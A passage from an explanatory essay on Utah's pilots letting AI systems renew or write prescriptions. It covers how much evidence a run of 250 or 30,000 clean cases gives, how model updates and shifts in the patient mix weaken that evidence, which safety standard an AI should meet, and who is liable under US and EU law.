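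The memorandum of May 2026 gives a better reply. It says that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give a short emergency supply using only the dispensing history. By this account, a renewal often involves less than the board said it should. But the memorandum also acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor learns things from meeting the patient that a text conversation doesn't provide. It proposes extra checks for riskier drugs. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days.

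In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote a letter supporting the board. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to act independently, and asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence. It also wanted researchers to check whether the system misses important problems or wrongly refuses renewals. The letter doesn't specify how many cases or what error rate would be enough, so it is hard to tell what evidence would persuade the college.

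By late 2026 the state had added Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for stable psychiatric patients, to the programme, and on 5 October it announced three more pilots. One of them, Nolla Health's, lets an AI system write first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels. Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and those for the next 400 within about a week, then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which suggests that the board's protest had some effect. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the state to continue.

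### What 250 clean renewals can show

Suppose that the chance of a serious event is p for each case and that cases are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If the true rate were any higher, there would have been a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

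| Cases with no serious event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one for a group of Doctronic's drugs) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases under the original contract) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The real rate may be far below the upper bound of 1.2%, but 250 renewals without a serious event can't rule out a rate that high. If an AI system renewed a million prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 12,000 serious events. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious event. If one occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so about 47,000 cases are needed.

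A few hundred cases can be enough to measure a common error. The eye-screening trial could estimate the software's miss rate reasonably well because about 200 participants had the disease and the software missed about 25 of them. Utah's phase one can similarly show whether the AI often disagrees with doctors, but not whether it occasionally renews a drug that kills someone.

Three features of the Utah data make the real bound weaker than 3/n. In phase one, a physician could stop a dangerous renewal before it reached the patient, so an absence of harm reflects the AI and the physician together. To assess the AI alone, reviewers would have to count the dangerous renewals it recommended. The count of harms also includes only those that people report. If they report only half of serious events, the bound doubles to 6/n. In phase three, physicians will read only 5% to 10% of renewals, so reviewing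 30,000 will take 300,000 to 600,000 renewals.

Nolla's conditions for moving to the next stage have a related problem. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and that the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't get the drug. The agreement test is useful because, with 100 patients, a system whose true agreement rate was 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. But the strength of the hard-stop test depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If only ten of the 100 did, catching all ten would be compatible with missing as many as 26% of such patients in the long run.

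### New versions and new patients

The bound applies to the software that handled the cases. Suppose a company handles 30,000 renewals in a year without a serious event but changes its model every month. The bound of 1 in 10,000 holds only if all twelve versions are equally safe. The latest version has handled about 2,500 cases, and its bound based on those alone is 1 in 833.

Doctronic plans changes of this kind. In its proposal to the state, it promises to update its guidelines regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some referrals too cautious. Tuning would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it would also move some borderline patients from a physician to the AI, and phase one provides no evidence about how the tuned system would treat them.

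A company can reuse some of the evidence from an old version of its AI by running the new version on stored cases and asking doctors to check only the decisions that change. This works well for retinal photographs, since both versions get exactly the same input. It works less well for conversations, because the new version might ask different questions or stop asking an important one, and the stored record contains only the answers to the old questions.

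A similar problem arises when the mix of patients changes. Suppose that only 300 of the 30,000 clean renewals were for people over 80. For that group, the upper bound on the rate of serious events is 1%. If the company then expands to a place where a fifth of the patients are over 80, the overall rate there could be as high as 1 in 500 without contradicting the original data. That is 20 times the bound for the original patients.

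According to the memorandum, Utah's users chose to take part and may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Doctronic's founders have discussed the system with officials in other states, including Texas and Arizona. The company's application to Utah relied partly on a study that both founders co-wrote. It compared Doctronic's AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, while someone renewing a heart drug may have a condition that has changed slowly since her last appointment.

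### Safe compared with what

Utah mostly compares the AI with the ways people already renew prescriptions. The College of Physicians wants proof that the AI is safe but doesn't say what it should be compared with. A system could be held to at least four standards, and it could meet one and fail another.

If an AI system only has to be as safe as the average doctor, regulators can approve it once replacing doctors would no longer increase expected harm. This standard takes account of the patients whom doctors now fail, but it can leave some patients worse off. Suppose half of a region's doctors make errors with 4% of patients and the other half with 6%. A model with a 4.5% error rate would beat the 5% average, but the better doctors' patients would see their risk rise from 4% to 4.5%. A model can also beat the average overall while doing badly on one condition, such as heart attacks. For prescription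 renewals, nobody has measured the average doctor's rate of serious harm.

Requiring the AI to match the best doctors would protect those patients. It also seems fair, since a company can give everyone its best model, which a hospital can't do with its best doctor. But this standard could delay the use of a helpful model. In the earlier example, the doctors made errors with 5% of a million patients and the model with 3%. If the best doctors made errors with only 2%, the model would be kept out of use, and there would be 20,000 more errors a year than if it replaced the doctors. There may also be no single best doctor to match, because the one who is best at finding torn aortas may be ordinary at adjusting insulin.

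Shared errors are a reason to require a model to be safer than the average doctor by some margin. In the same example, the model had a 12% chance of doing worse than the doctors. To reduce that chance to 1% with the same correlation, its expected error rate would have to be about 1.2%, roughly a quarter of the doctors' rate. The objection is that requiring this margin would rule out a model that would probably prevent many thousands of errors, even though a large trial on representative patients could make much of the margin unnecessary. A regulator could reasonably require a wide margin for a model without such a trial, and a narrow one for a model with good trial results and doctors ready to take over again.

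The least demanding standard is that the AI should be better than no care. According to the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and for someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, the alternative to an AI renewal is going without. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. But an AI renewal can help with only some of these. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including the price of the drugs. That would be 37,500 deaths nationally and, since Utah has about 1% of the US population, fewer than 400 there. The system would have to remove all of that difficulty to prevent them all.

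Another objection is that people who do have a doctor will use the AI too. The pilot is open to them, and the state told the board that doctors can't opt their patients out. If a patient's own doctor would have noticed a failing kidney at the next renewal, an AI that is only better than nothing isn't good enough. That standard makes most sense where a programme can limit itself to people without access to a doctor, or where almost nobody has access, as in parts of Kenya.

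The state's rule for choosing pilots is to demand more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo, much as the earlier analysis of expected harm would suggest. By that rule, acne cream is a reasonable place to start, but a good record with it is no reason to trust the same company with blood thinners.

### Who is liable when no clinician decided

Suppose an AI system tells the woman with chest pain to wait until morning, no clinician sees the exchange, and she has a heart attack overnight. If a nurse had given her the same advice, she could sue for malpractice, and the court would ask what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. US law has no settled equivalent for software. She could sue the clinic for choosing the system or failing to supervise it, or the developer for selling a defective product.

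The claim against the developer may be difficult. Product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. She would also need evidence of what was wrong with the model, and the developer controls that evidence. FDA clearance usually wouldn't block her claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims about devices that had passed the agency's strictest review, but nearly all AI devices go through less demanding reviews.

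The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail and carry insurance, and the company behind IDx-DR has said that it does. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state now prohibits companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to self-insure or buy insurance that covers the AI.

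Every renewal in Utah also carries the name of a licensed physician. According to the state's Frequently Asked Questions page, licensing standards for these clinicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the contract. In it, the licensing division agreed not to discipline physicians for relying on the AI when they act as the named prescriber, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue the named physician, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen the prescription before it took effect, so the name doesn't show that anyone considered the decision.

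Shared faults also make it harder for a company to pay injured patients. A doctor's mistakes usually produce one claim at a time, but if a shared fault reached 6,000 patients and seriously harmed 1% of them, a startup could face 60 claims at once, or $60 million at $1 million each. A right to sue does little for patients if the company's insurance runs out, which is a good reason for a state not to let a small company insure itself.

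Utah's promise covers only the state's own enforcement. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot could stop quickly if the FDA changed its mind.

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same year, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm caused by defects. Utah is considering licensing AI much as it licenses physicians, with a supervised "digital residency" before full practice. Regulators could withdraw such a licence, but they would have to decide whether it covered the next version of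 the model.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is plausible. Developers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control.

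Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A wrong answer isn't automatically a defect, since even a model much better than doctors will sometimes be wrong. If the woman with chest pain lived in Europe, the court would have to decide whether she was entitled to expect an AI system as safe as an average doctor, or a safer one.
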